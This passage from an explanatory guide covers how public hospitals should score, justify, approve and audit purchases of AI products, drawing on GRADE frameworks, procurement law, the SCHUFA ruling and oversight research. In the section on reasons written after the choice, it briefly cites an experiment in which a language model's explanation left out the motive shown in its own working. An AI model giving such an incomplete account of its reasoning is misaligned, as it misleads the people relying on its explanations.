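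Alonso-Coello and colleagues illustrate the format with bedaquiline, a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Their example adapts a World Health Organization recommendation made when little was known about the drug. The evidence suggested about 10 more deaths per 100 patients who took it, but the estimate ranged from no extra deaths to 89. The panel also judged that the drug had a large effect on clearing the bacteria from patients' samples.

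The panel could not agree on whether the drug's benefits outweighed its harms, so it voted. Ten members thought the benefits were greater, four disagreed, and two, including the chair, abstained. The panel recommended the drug for at most six months and only under narrow conditions. One condition was that doctors could not put together an effective combination of four other drugs. The panel promised to revise the recommendation in 2015, or earlier if substantial new data arrived.

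Because this recommendation comes with its reasons, a reader who disagrees can see exactly where, which a bare verdict of "use with caution" would not allow. She may think that four votes out of 16 was too much opposition on a question of life and death, or that the upper estimate of 89 deaths should have settled the matter. She can also spot a slip, since confidence in the evidence is "very low" in the recommendation but "low" in the detailed justification.

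### Adapting the format to an AI purchase

Moberg, Oxman and colleagues (2018), in *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework*, describe a version for health system decisions, which is closer to a purchase. It starts with a problem and compares options for solving it, so a hospital would ask how to treat sepsis patients sooner and compare options such as a prediction tool and extra nursing checks. A technical team gathers the evidence and a panel makes the judgements. In a hospital, the analyst could fill in the evidence and leave the judgements blank until the panel meets.

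The format also has criteria for diagnostic tests, which suit AI products that raise alarms or suggest diagnoses. These include the test's accuracy and how certain the link is between its result and what staff do next. The link matters because an accurate alarm doesn't help patients if no one on the ward is free to respond. The invented extract below applies some of these criteria to the earlier example of a sepsis tool tested in intensive care and intended for general wards.

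| Criterion | Judgement | Evidence | Further considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem a priority? | Yes | A local audit found late treatment in 9 of 40 sepsis cases | Delays were worst at night |
| How accurate is the tool on our wards? | Don't know | In intensive care it caught 85 of 100 cases, with 90 false alarms among 900 other patients | With fewer sepsis cases on the wards, about one alarm in seven would be correct |
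| Will an alarm lead to earlier treatment? | Probably no | None from similar wards | One doctor covers 60 patients at night |
| What would be the effect on equity? | Don't know | No results by ethnic group | The supplier has until 14 November to send them |

The conclusion might read: "Test the tool for two months with the alarms hidden from staff, because we do not know its accuracy on our wards and have nobody to answer extra alarms at night." The reasons come from the second and third rows, so a reader can trace them.

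In this format, "research evidence" means facts from studies that used systematic and explicit methods. Routine data, assumptions and logic go under "additional considerations". A risk score calculated from a supplier's answers therefore belongs under "additional considerations", with each rating beside the criterion it concerns. The total does not need its own row, and omitting that row makes it harder for the panel to use the total in place of a judgement.

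Hospitals would have to shorten the format. Guideline panels often rely on systematic reviews that take months, and few AI products have enough studies to review. Alonso-Coello and colleagues expect organisations to tailor the criteria, so a hospital could use four or five for a low-risk product and the full list for one that affects diagnosis. Panel members should also declare their interests for each purchase, as guideline panels using the format are meant to do for each question.

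Both accounts come from the people who designed the format. They tried it on real examples and with guideline panels, which is evidence that panels can use it, but user testing can't settle whether panels make better decisions with it. The format has no formula for combining the judgements, so a panel can fill in every row and then reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. An approver should check that each reason in the conclusion matches a row.

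### A one-page card or a full report

A complete record is long, and the approver may have little time. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested whether people write better recommendations from a short summary or a full report. The summary was a card that began with a description of the AI system and its legal risk level. It then listed benefits, risks with the matching safeguards, the data the system uses and how well its models perform, and ended with contact details and certificates. The report covered the same subjects in more detail.

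The 235 participants, all living in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each read a card about one system and a report about another, then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words about each. Both systems were hypothetical and belonged to a supermarket. One recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee to recommend or oppose the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank the organisation or to ask it to remove the system.

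Two of the researchers rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing whether its writer had used the card or the report. An email scored 1 if it was vague, could have been about any AI system and contained no arguments. To score 5, it had to be specific, make a clear recommendation and give varied arguments on topics such as risks, benefits, data and safeguards. The two raters agreed 85% of the time and resolved the rest through discussion.

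| Group | Average rating, report | Average rating, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card led to better emails in less time in all three groups. Quality rose by at least one point on a five-point scale, with the largest gain among the developers. Preferences were more mixed. Among the public, 70% chose the card, but only 58% of the developers and compliance experts did, and some participants found it too simple for a complex decision.

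The ratings measured how well people argued, so someone who recommended a dangerous system with four specific arguments could have scored well. The rating criteria and the card's layout both covered risks and safeguards, so the card may have served partly as an outline for the email. The raters had helped create the card, and although they did not know who had used it, they could have guessed from its phrases in an email. Nobody in the study was choosing a hospital product or would be affected by the result.

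Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards should replace detailed reports, especially where an organisation has to prove that it complied with rules. A hospital could put a one-page card on top of the full record, with a page reference for each claim. The GRADE format is layered in a similar way, with short summaries that link to fuller evidence. The card for the scribe should list the untested accents, because an approver short of time may read only the card.

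### What public buyers owe to losing bidders

A public hospital also has to explain its choice to people outside the hospital. In the UK, it sends an assessment summary to every supplier whose bid reached the final assessment in a competitive tender. Section 51 of the Procurement Act requires a standstill of at least eight working days, which gives unsuccessful suppliers time to consider the reasons.

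The UK government's *Guidance on Assessment Summaries* (2024) explains that the summary must give suppliers their score for each criterion and sub-criterion, their total, and an explanation of each score that refers to their own tender. Losing suppliers must also receive the winner's scores and explanations. A buyer cannot just repeat the criterion and say whether the tender met it. This is much like the distinction between giving a reason and restating the score, but here the law requires the reason.

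For a bid to supply a sepsis tool, a weak explanation would be "The tender demonstrated good clinical evidence and scored 3 out of 5." A better one would be "Section 4 of the tender reports a test on 1,000 patients at two hospitals, which meets the requirement for outside testing. It gives no results by ethnic group, which a score of 4 required." The second version also explains why the bid did not score higher, which the guidance recommends. If there are very many criteria or they are very complex, the buyer may concentrate on the most important parts of the tender, but it should give every supplier the same level of detail.

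Article 55 of the EU's 2014 public procurement directive (2014/24/EU) sets out a similar duty. Buyers must tell bidders about the award decision as soon as possible. If a losing bidder asks in writing, the buyer has 15 days to give its reasons for rejecting the tender, the winner's name, and the characteristics and relative advantages of the winning tender. When a standstill applies, a separate directive on legal remedies requires buyers to send a summary of these reasons with the award decision. UK buyers do not have to write a direct comparison, because a losing bidder can compare the two sets of scores and explanations itself.

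A hospital that has already explained each mark by reference to the bid has most of its reply ready when a losing supplier challenges the decision. Good explanations won't prevent every challenge. In the NHS chest-scan programme, losing suppliers sent queries to every network.

### Criteria that bidders never saw

A risk score can unintentionally add a new criterion to a tender. Suppose supplier A earns 78 points on the published criteria and supplier B earns 74. A manager then runs both through a scoring tool, which gives A a risk score of 70 and B a risk score of 20. He deducts a tenth of each risk score from that supplier's total, so B wins by 72 points to 71.

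The hospital now has no lawful way to explain the result. If A's assessment summary gives the published scores, A will see that it beat the winner by four points. If the summary mentions the deduction, it reveals a criterion bidders never saw. Under the Act, the winning tender is the one that meets the buyer's requirements and best satisfies the award criteria, assessed by the method and relative importance the buyer set out. Suppliers use those criteria to decide what to put in a bid, and A might have paid for another safety test if it had known the test would count.

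Buyers have limited room to change the criteria partway through. In a flexible procedure with several rounds, they may refine a criterion if the tender documents allow it and they have not yet invited final tenders. They may not do so if the change would have let a supplier that has already dropped out progress further.

The hospital should therefore put the concerns behind the score into the tender from the start. It can set a condition of participation that tests the supplier's finances, if this is a proportionate way to check that the supplier can perform the contract. It can require results for each main patient group, or award marks for them. The risk score itself would be harder to use as a criterion, because award criteria must be clear, measurable and specific. Bidders would need to know the tool's questions and weights, and the hospital would find it difficult to defend using a language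 model that gives a different score on each run.

A serious risk that the criteria do not cover can justify awarding no contract, but not moving the contract to the runner-up.

### Giving reasons without giving away secrets

Giving a losing bidder full reasons can expose information that the winner wants to keep from its competitors. An explanation of why the winner scored well on clinical evidence might reveal how it trained its model or which hospitals supplied the data. Section 94 of the Procurement Act lets a buyer withhold information that is a trade secret or would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests if disclosed, but only if there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. The buyer must tell the recipient that it has withheld information and on which ground. The EU directive also allows buyers to withhold details that would harm legitimate commercial interests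 or fair competition.

The *Guidance on Assessment Summaries* suggests that buyers ask bidders to list their sensitive information when they submit their tenders and to justify each item. Buyers do not have to agree that an item is sensitive, and they should discourage bidders from marking the whole bid confidential. Even after redaction, the explanation must let losing bidders understand the winner's score.

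Assessors can often avoid revealing sensitive details by describing what the bid achieves instead of how. For example, "The tender reports results for six patient groups, all above the minimum" justifies a high mark without disclosing the training method. The guidance also advises assessors to keep sensitive details out of their marking notes, so that the buyer has less to redact later. But an approver may need those details, such as the name of the outside company whose model the product depends on, to judge the risk. The hospital can put them in a restricted annex to the decision record and refer to the annex in the notes.

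### Reasons written after the choice

If a panel chooses a supplier before asking an analyst to write up the reasons, the analyst already knows which answer the reasons have to support. Even an honest analyst will remember the winner's strengths more readily than the doubts that nearly changed the result, so the document may describe a more orderly decision than the one the panel made.

Language models make such documents much easier to produce. The analyst can ask a model to justify choosing supplier B and get a page of sensible reasons in seconds. She might get the same for supplier A. If she asks for both justifications and they are equally convincing, neither is evidence that the panel chose well. A justification may also include a reason nobody on the panel considered, or attribute a claim to a part of the tender that doesn't contain it. In the bonus experiment by So and Imas, one model's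 explanation left out the motive that appeared in its working.

It is better to record the reasons while the panel is marking the bids. The guidance on assessment summaries advises buyers to design their marking templates with the summary in mind, so that they can reuse what assessors wrote. Each assessor would enter a score and a sentence explaining it before the panel meets, and the chair would record any change and the reason for it during the meeting. Writing the final document would then mostly involve editing these notes.

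A language model can help with that editing if the analyst gives it only the dated notes and tells it to add nothing. She should check every reason against a note and every reference against the tender. The hospital should keep the model's instructions and first draft with the record, for the same reason it keeps the inputs to a scoring tool.

Outsiders may eventually read these drafts. Connorton and Dennis, writing in *Record keeping and challenge risk* about the UK rules before the current Act, say that courts will more often than not let a losing bidder that sues obtain copies of procurement documents. A prompt such as "give me reasons why B should win", dated two days after the panel chose B, would be hard to explain.

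A legal challenge can also delay the contract. *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust*, an account by the law firm CMS of the first judgment under the new Act, describes a dispute over hospital car parking in Wales. In May 2026 the court refused to lift the automatic suspension that prevented two health bodies from signing the contract. It did not decide whether they had chosen the wrong supplier. A hospital that needs an AI product by winter could suffer from such a delay even if it eventually wins the case.

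Sometimes a panel member realises after the meeting that an important reason is missing from the notes. The analyst should add it under its own date, with the member's name and an explanation of why it is late. If the reason could have changed the result, the panel should meet again before anyone signs.

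## Keeping a named person answerable

Being answerable for a purchase takes more than signing the decision record. Someone is answerable if others can ask for her reasons, she can give them, she had the power to decide otherwise, and she faces consequences if her reasons were poor. The consequences can be mild, such as having to explain herself to the hospital's board, put the problem right or give up her authority to approve AI purchases.

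Blaming someone requires much less than keeping them answerable. Suppose a manager signs for an AI scribe on her first day because her predecessor has left and the contract is due. If the scribe later leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, the hospital can blame her, since her name is on the form. But she has no reasons to give for the purchase, and she never had a real chance to refuse it.

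### Tests of a real signature

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to reduce its risks. The person needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out, including staying attentive) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three are together enough to make the person morally responsible.

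Sterz and colleagues write mainly about people who supervise systems, such as an operator with a stop button. An approver decides before the product is in use, but the conditions Sterz and colleagues describe suggest five tests of her sign-off.

| Test | What the approver needs | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power to refuse the purchase or attach conditions | Find her role and spending limit in the hospital's rules on who may approve what |
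| Time | Enough hours to read the file before the deadline | Compare the date the file arrived with the date she signed |
| Access to the evidence | The documents behind the score, including any restricted annex | Look at which documents she opened |
| Competence | Enough knowledge to notice a wrong rating, or an adviser who has it | Ask her to explain the product's main risk in her own words |
| Freedom to refuse | Confidence that a refusal will stand and will not damage her career | Look at what happened after earlier refusals |

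A hospital can fail the last test without noticing. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the outcome, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. An approver has a pseudo-option if executives have already announced the launch date, or if they get someone else to sign whenever she refuses.

The tests do not cover intentions. A sponsor determined to get the scribe could pass all five and be fully answerable for the purchase, yet be a poor check on its risks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing a system badly. The hospital therefore still needs declarations of interest.

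Sterz and colleagues reach their conditions by argument and accept that other definitions of effective oversight are possible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a lack of choice affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. They had up to seven seconds in each to pick an action or reject them all. A simulated AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the participant's group. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

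People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose answers did not differ significantly. People with a single option also felt that they knew less and had less to do with causing the crash. All the groups held the AI's developer responsible to a similar degree, so taking away people's choice did not shift responsibility to the developer.

The participants who had a choice felt more responsible, even though nothing they did in the last round could have saved the drone. An approver may likewise feel responsible for a choice that was never real, so a hospital can't tell whether a signature reflected a real choice by asking the approver how responsible they feel. The experiment was a simulation without real consequences, and it measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how much responsibility they deserve.

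Participants with one option chose correctly more often than everyone else, because the AI system had left them only the right action in the first nine rounds. If a tool were that reliable, giving people a choice would add responsibility but also mistakes. Hospitals rarely have evidence that their scoring tools are that reliable.

### When the last person takes the blame

Some critics think that human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people often can't do the oversight the policies require. Green also found that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch the errors, and that this lets suppliers and government agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

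Suppose a hospital knows that its scoring tool gives too little weight to untested accents. Changing the weight once would correct every affected score, but the hospital keeps the tool as it is because analysts can always override it. The analysts then have to find the same fault in every file. If the fault puts ten products in the wrong tier and the analysts catch six, four errors remain, and the analysts who missed them look careless.

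In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the position those analysts are in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. They also had no indicator for some other valves, which a worker had mistakenly left closed after a test two days earlier. The press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks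 about problems with the pipe whose blockage began the accident and had kept the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects that the coverage concentrated on the operators and neglected the people who had designed the control room, cut corners on maintenance or failed to enforce standards.

An approver who receives only "34, low risk" on a cover sheet is like a control-room operator reading the wrong tank. But the approver has weeks to decide instead of minutes, she can ask for missing documents, and the hospital cannot buy the product until she signs. If she has that time and access, the hospital can fairly expect more of her than of the operator.

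The doctor who later uses the product is more exposed to blame. If she checks 30 notes in a day and fails to notice an allergy that the AI scribe left out, the hospital can point to its rule that doctors check every note. It may then never examine why it bought a scribe that leaves out allergies.

### Proving that oversight works

Green would move the main duty of oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

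A public hospital could apply this to its scoring tool by having the board approve the tool at an open meeting before anyone uses it. One review would cover many purchases but would still take staff and time that a small hospital may lack, so several hospitals could share it. The board can also come to approve tools without scrutinizing them, so its members need time, evidence and the freedom to refuse as much as the approver does.

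Evidence that people can oversee one tool may not apply to another, so the hospital should test its own reviewers. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, an American nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, makes a similar argument about AI that helps to read X-rays. An organisation can require a clinician to look at each image, but a brief glance does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. The hospital has to define what clinicians should check and audit whether the check works.

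A hospital could give an analyst 20 old purchase files and change the scores in ten of them so that the tier is wrong. An analyst who normally spots half of such errors has about one chance in 1,000 of catching all ten (0.5 to the power of 10). One who spots 80% has about an 11% chance. The hospital can therefore use ten altered files to identify a poor reviewer, but not to reliably tell a good one from an excellent one. The ten unaltered files show whether the analyst is rejecting every score.

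She may also read more carefully because she knows it is a test. Mixing altered files with her normal work would give a more realistic result, but someone would have to correct the scores before they affected a real purchase. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, even if they don't know when.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Even if reviewers are tested, they are still answerable for a tool they did not choose. The people who chose the tool and set its weights should answer for those decisions. If the scribe fails on patients with strong regional accents, an investigation could divide the questions as follows.

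| Person or company | Answerable for | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Accurate test results | Did it disclose what it knew about accents? |
| Person who chose the scoring tool | Evidence that the tool suits the hospital's purchases | Had anyone tested it on similar products? |
| Owner of the weights and cutoffs | The tool's rules | Why did accents count for only a fifth of the score? |
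| Analyst | The evidence check and the recommendation | What did she read, and which gaps did she report? |
| Executive in charge of reviews | Time, staff and expertise | Did the analyst have enough hours to read the file? |
| Approver | The purchase as a whole | Why did she accept the remaining risk? |

Sharing responsibility is risky because everyone can blame someone else. Each duty therefore needs one named person, and the approver should remain answerable for the purchase even when others made mistakes. If the supplier gave false results, the approver could reasonably answer that they had checked them with two other hospitals, but it would not be enough to say that the tool rated the purchase low risk.

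### European law and the SCHUFA test

European data protection law addresses the case where a person nominally decides but a score determines the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because the GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), a company that a hospital rejects for a high risk score can't normally invoke Article 22. A sole trader might be able to, because a score for her business may also be a score for her.

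The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a credit score in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the results to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, the company told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

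The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. A bank employee's signature on the refusal would not change that finding.

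The judges were also concerned about a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it did not have the information.

A hospital can use this reasoning to test its own purchases, though the law does not require it. It should count how often the outcome follows the score, separately for high and low scores. If 30 products land in the high tier over three years and the hospital rejects 29, the pattern resembles the banks' refusals. The hospital's analysts may have reached the same conclusions independently, but the hospital can show this only if they recorded their ratings before seeing the scores.

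It should also ask the approver to explain how the tool produced a particular score. If only the tool's supplier can explain it, the hospital is in the same position as the bank. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, so the comparison may be grounds for suspicion but can't establish who decided.

The judgment may matter more directly to patients. If a hospital buys software that scores patients, and staff almost always follow the score when refusing treatment, a patient could argue that the score was the decision. Under Article 22 as the CJEU quoted it, such decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards. An analyst should therefore find out before the purchase how strongly staff will rely on the product's output. The judgment does not bind British courts, because the UK had already left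 the EU.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers the scoring tool

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act can apply to a system that processes no personal data. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, as Sterz and colleagues explain. Most tools that score purchases do not appear to count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. It includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not rating companies or products for a hospital's purchasing department.

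A tool that rates a sole trader's creditworthiness could be an exception and fall within the list. A spreadsheet that only applies rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. The product being scored has to be classified separately, since diagnostic software may be high-risk even if the tool that scored it is not. A hospital should check the Act's current text and start dates before relying on these classifications.

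### Ontario's joint principles

*Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written jointly by the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner, is broader and covers AI that public bodies develop, acquire or use. Under these principles, institutions should be accountable for their AI systems, which should be valid, reliable, safe and transparent, protect privacy and support human rights.

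Under the accountability principle, an institution should name one or more people to oversee each AI system and to pause or decommission it if its outputs become unsafe or unreliable. The institution should document its decisions about design and use, and be ready to explain the system in plain language to an independent oversight body and make any corrections that body orders. Groups or communities affected by a decision should receive meaningful information and a chance to challenge it.

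These measures provide much of what is needed to keep a named person answerable. Someone has the power to act, the records contain her reasons, and an outside body can question her and order changes. Staff should also be able to report a breach to that body without fear of reprisal, which would protect an analyst whose manager tells her to lower a tier. However, the principles don't themselves create an oversight body with enforcement powers, or require the person who oversees a system to be the one who approved buying it.

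The principles may also apply to the scoring tool. The commissioners define AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A language model that rates suppliers fits this definition, but a spreadsheet that adds up fixed points may not. An Ontario hospital that uses a language model to score purchases should therefore name someone to oversee that model, as well as someone for each product.

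Torys' *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) notes that the principles do not necessarily add legal obligations. But the IPC and OHRC will use them to judge whether organisations' use of AI is consistent with existing privacy and human rights duties, so a hospital that ignores them takes a risk. Legal 500's *Part 2* (2026), a commentary for healthcare buyers, recommends settling documentation requirements in the contract rather than requesting the information once the product is in use. It also suggests asking suppliers when a hospital can suspend or withdraw the system.

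### Attestation by the business owner

An approver answers for what she knew when she signed, but the product and its use can change afterwards. At Advocate Health, Wells and colleagues require the business owner of every deployed AI product to attest at regular intervals that five statements are still true. The table lists the statements with evidence that the owner of an AI scribe could attach.

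| The owner confirms that | Possible evidence for an AI scribe |
|---|---|
| The use still matches the approved one | A list of active functions and the departments using them |
| The data and ways of working have not changed substantially | The supplier's update log and a list of changes to the record system |
| The product delivers the expected benefits | Minutes spent on each note, compared with the baseline |
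| No unforeseen risks have appeared | Incident reports and complaints since the last attestation |
| New regulations raise no concerns | A dated note from the legal department |

If the original review found specific risks, the owner must also explain how she will evaluate each one, with measurements where possible. For the scribe, she could compare error rates for patients with and without strong regional accents. High-risk products also need regular training for their users and a label summarising the review.

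The business owner's personal stake in the product gives her a reason to report that all is well. An attestation without evidence could become a yearly formality. Someone from another department should check a random sample of attestations against the underlying figures. A missed deadline should have a consequence, such as suspending the product until the owner responds.

If the owner leaves, the hospital should name a successor and give her the decision record and a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to make her own attestation. She can answer for letting the hospital keep using the AI, though not for her predecessor's reasons.

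### Reassessment when the use changes

Wells and colleagues warn that ready access to a product makes it easier for staff to use it for unapproved purposes. For example, a nurse on a general ward might use a sepsis tool bought for intensive care, where fewer of its alarms are false. The Ontario commissioners want a comprehensive assessment of any new use, and the government tools in New South Wales and Canada also require new assessments after changes.

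A hospital can make this rule easier to apply by listing the triggers in advance: a new function, a different group of patients, a new language, a new underlying model, or the removal of a human check. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any such changes it makes, since an update could switch on referral suggestions in an AI scribe that the hospital had approved only for transcription.

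Not every change needs a full review. The analyst can first check which ratings the change affects and whether any would put the product in a higher tier. If the health service moves the scribe from one outpatient clinic to another with similar patients, a short note may be enough. If it moves the scribe to a mental health ward, where a wrong word could change how staff judge a patient's suicide risk, the approver should decide again.

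### Authority to switch the product off

When a product fails, a hospital has to act before the next committee meeting. The Health Data Management article distinguishes between an immediate override by the user, suspending the product across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to restart. Before deployment, the hospital should settle who makes each of these decisions. It should then test the arrangements with drills and incident reviews.

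Stopping an AI tool should be easier than restarting it. With a sepsis tool, for example, any nurse could ignore a single alarm, and the senior doctor on duty could suspend the tool on a ward at 3 a.m. without asking the approver. Restarting it could require the clinical safety officer to confirm what went wrong and the business owner to agree that the repair works. If the supplier could restart it alone, the hospital would lose control over that decision.

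The authority to suspend a product is of little use if staff can't work without it. A hospital that closed its typing service after buying an AI scribe may have no practical way to suspend the scribe for a month. It needs a fallback that staff have practised, and a contract that doesn't charge the full fee during a suspension caused by a fault. If it withdraws the product permanently, it should keep the product's records and outputs for as long as the law requires. The Ontario commissioners include this in their account of decommissioning because the institution needs the records to explain past actions and find out whom the failures affected.

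### How to audit overrides

The hospital should also check how its analysts use the scoring tool. It can start by counting each analyst's overrides and recording whether each one raised or lowered the tier. The example below is invented.

| Analyst | Products reviewed | Tiers raised | Tiers lowered | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 40 | 5 | 3 | 20% |
| C | 40 | 2 | 18 | 50% |
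| D | 40 | 18 | 2 | 50% |

A's override rate of 0% may mean that the tool was right about all 40 products. It may also mean that she follows it without checking, or that she avoids overrides because each one takes two hours of paperwork. Or she might change the questionnaire answers until the tool gives the tier she wants, which would not count as an override. Her locked ratings and the tool's saved versions can help distinguish these explanations. If her own rating pointed to a different tier in 12 cases and she accepted the tool's tier every time, an auditor should read those 12 files.

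C and D each override half of the tiers, but C lowers them and D raises them. C may be correcting a tool that treats every clinical product as high risk, or she may be giving in to sponsors. An auditor can check whether the lowered tiers cluster around one department or supplier. D may be too cautious, or she may have found a fault in the tool. If 15 of her 18 reasons for raising a tier mention untested accents, the hospital should correct the tool, as Green's argument implies, rather than leave her to override it each time.

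Differences between analysts can also come from the types of products they review. If C reviews scanners and D reviews back-office software, their rates aren't comparable. Assigning some products at random would help, as would having a second analyst rate a sample of each analyst's files without seeing the original conclusions.

Override rates based on few reviews can also be misleading. An analyst with no overrides in ten reviews could have a true rate as high as 26%, and one with five in ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% (both at 95% confidence). A hospital that makes ten purchases a year should use the rates to decide which files to read, not to measure performance. A target such as "override 10% of scores" would encourage analysts to invent disagreements.

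### Learning about rejected products

The hospital can check whether an override was right much more easily when it buys the product than when it rejects it. If it buys 16 of the products whose tiers C lowered and two cause serious problems, an auditor can find those two. But if it rejects 16 of the products whose tiers D raised and 13 would have been safe and useful, its records won't show that.

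This gives analysts a reason to be overcautious. C has to answer for her mistakes because they harm people the hospital can identify. D's mistakes stay hidden, though they can also cause harm, for example if a sepsis tool she rejected would have led to earlier treatment. An audit that counts only the failures of products the hospital bought will make D look like the better analyst, even if her decisions did more harm to patients.

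The hospital can find other hospitals that bought the products it rejected and ask how those products performed, though those hospitals may have different patients or more staff. It can also have a second panel review a sample of rejected files without knowing the original decision. This would show whether the panels disagree, but not which one was right.

A pilot can provide actual outcomes. The hospital could randomly choose a few products that it would otherwise have narrowly rejected and test them while staff keep using their existing methods. For example, a sepsis tool could run with its alarms hidden, so the analyst could later compare the alarms with the patients' diagnoses. The hospital should exclude any product that could injure someone before staff noticed a fault.

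## A purchase worked through from score to signature

The following purchase is invented, but the studies and court cases relevant to it are real. A public hospital in the UK wants software that examines chest X-rays before a radiologist does. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a similar tool, trialled at several hospitals, that marks and labels abnormal areas and moves abnormal X-rays up the queue for urgent reading. Two suppliers, A and B, bid for the contract.

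### The rules and the first scores

The tender documents explain that a scoring tool will turn each supplier's answers to a questionnaire into five risk ratings from 0 to 100. They list the questions and weights and describe what earns each rating. A weighted total below 33 is low risk, 33 to under 66 is moderate, and 66 or more is high. Any rating of 75 or more puts the product in the high tier and bars an award, whatever the total. Under the guide, the evidence rating must be at least 75 if the bid has no results from a hospital uninvolved in developing the product.

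Two analysts also rate each bid. The tool's rating stands if both analysts' ratings are within ten points of it. Otherwise, the analysts agree on a rating and write down why. The contract goes to the bid with the most marks for quality and price among those the rule does not bar. A has 82 marks and B has 77.

| Dimension | Weight | A's rating | A's points | B's rating | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
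| Clinical harm | 0.30 | 40 | 12.00 | 50 | 15.00 |
| Evidence | 0.25 | 35 | 8.75 | 45 | 11.25 |
| Data protection | 0.20 | 20 | 4.00 | 50 | 10.00 |
| Security and integration | 0.15 | 20 | 3.00 | 40 | 6.00 |
| Supplier stability | 0.10 | 20 | 2.00 | 40 | 4.00 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **29.75 (low)** | | **46.25 (moderate)** |

On these figures, A is both the safer product and the better bid.

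### What the analysts find in A's evidence

The analysts, a radiographer and a data scientist, rate both bids before a colleague shows them the tool's ratings. The radiographer rates A's evidence 75 and the data scientist rates it 85, while the tool rates it 35. The tool's rating is low because A said it had validated its product externally at three hospitals, and the tool simply counts hospitals. An appendix to A's bid lists the same three hospitals as sources of the X-rays used to develop the product.

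*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains why external validation matters. Internal validation tests a system on data from the dataset used to train it, so the hospital, the period and the mix of patients are the same. External validation uses data new to the system. The guide cites a review in which most models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop in performance of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

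The analysts can't look up how much A's performance is likely to drop. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found only six studies that met its strict criteria for reporting both kinds of validation, and none concerned X-rays.

The drop may be small. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), by the developers of a Thai product, reports the kind of test that A lacks. They trained the product on 874,858 chest X-rays from one hospital. Its average AUROC (the chance that it ranks an X-ray with a disease above one without) was 0.994 at that hospital and 0.970 across 13 hospitals.

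But a product can also flag too many X-rays to be useful for sorting a queue. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested models on new datasets without changing their thresholds for flagging an X-ray. Most combinations of model and dataset had very high sensitivity and very low specificity, so the models caught most of the disease but also flagged many X-rays without it. If A flagged 700 of every 1,000 X-rays as urgent, the radiologists would have little help deciding which to read first.

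### Asking A to explain

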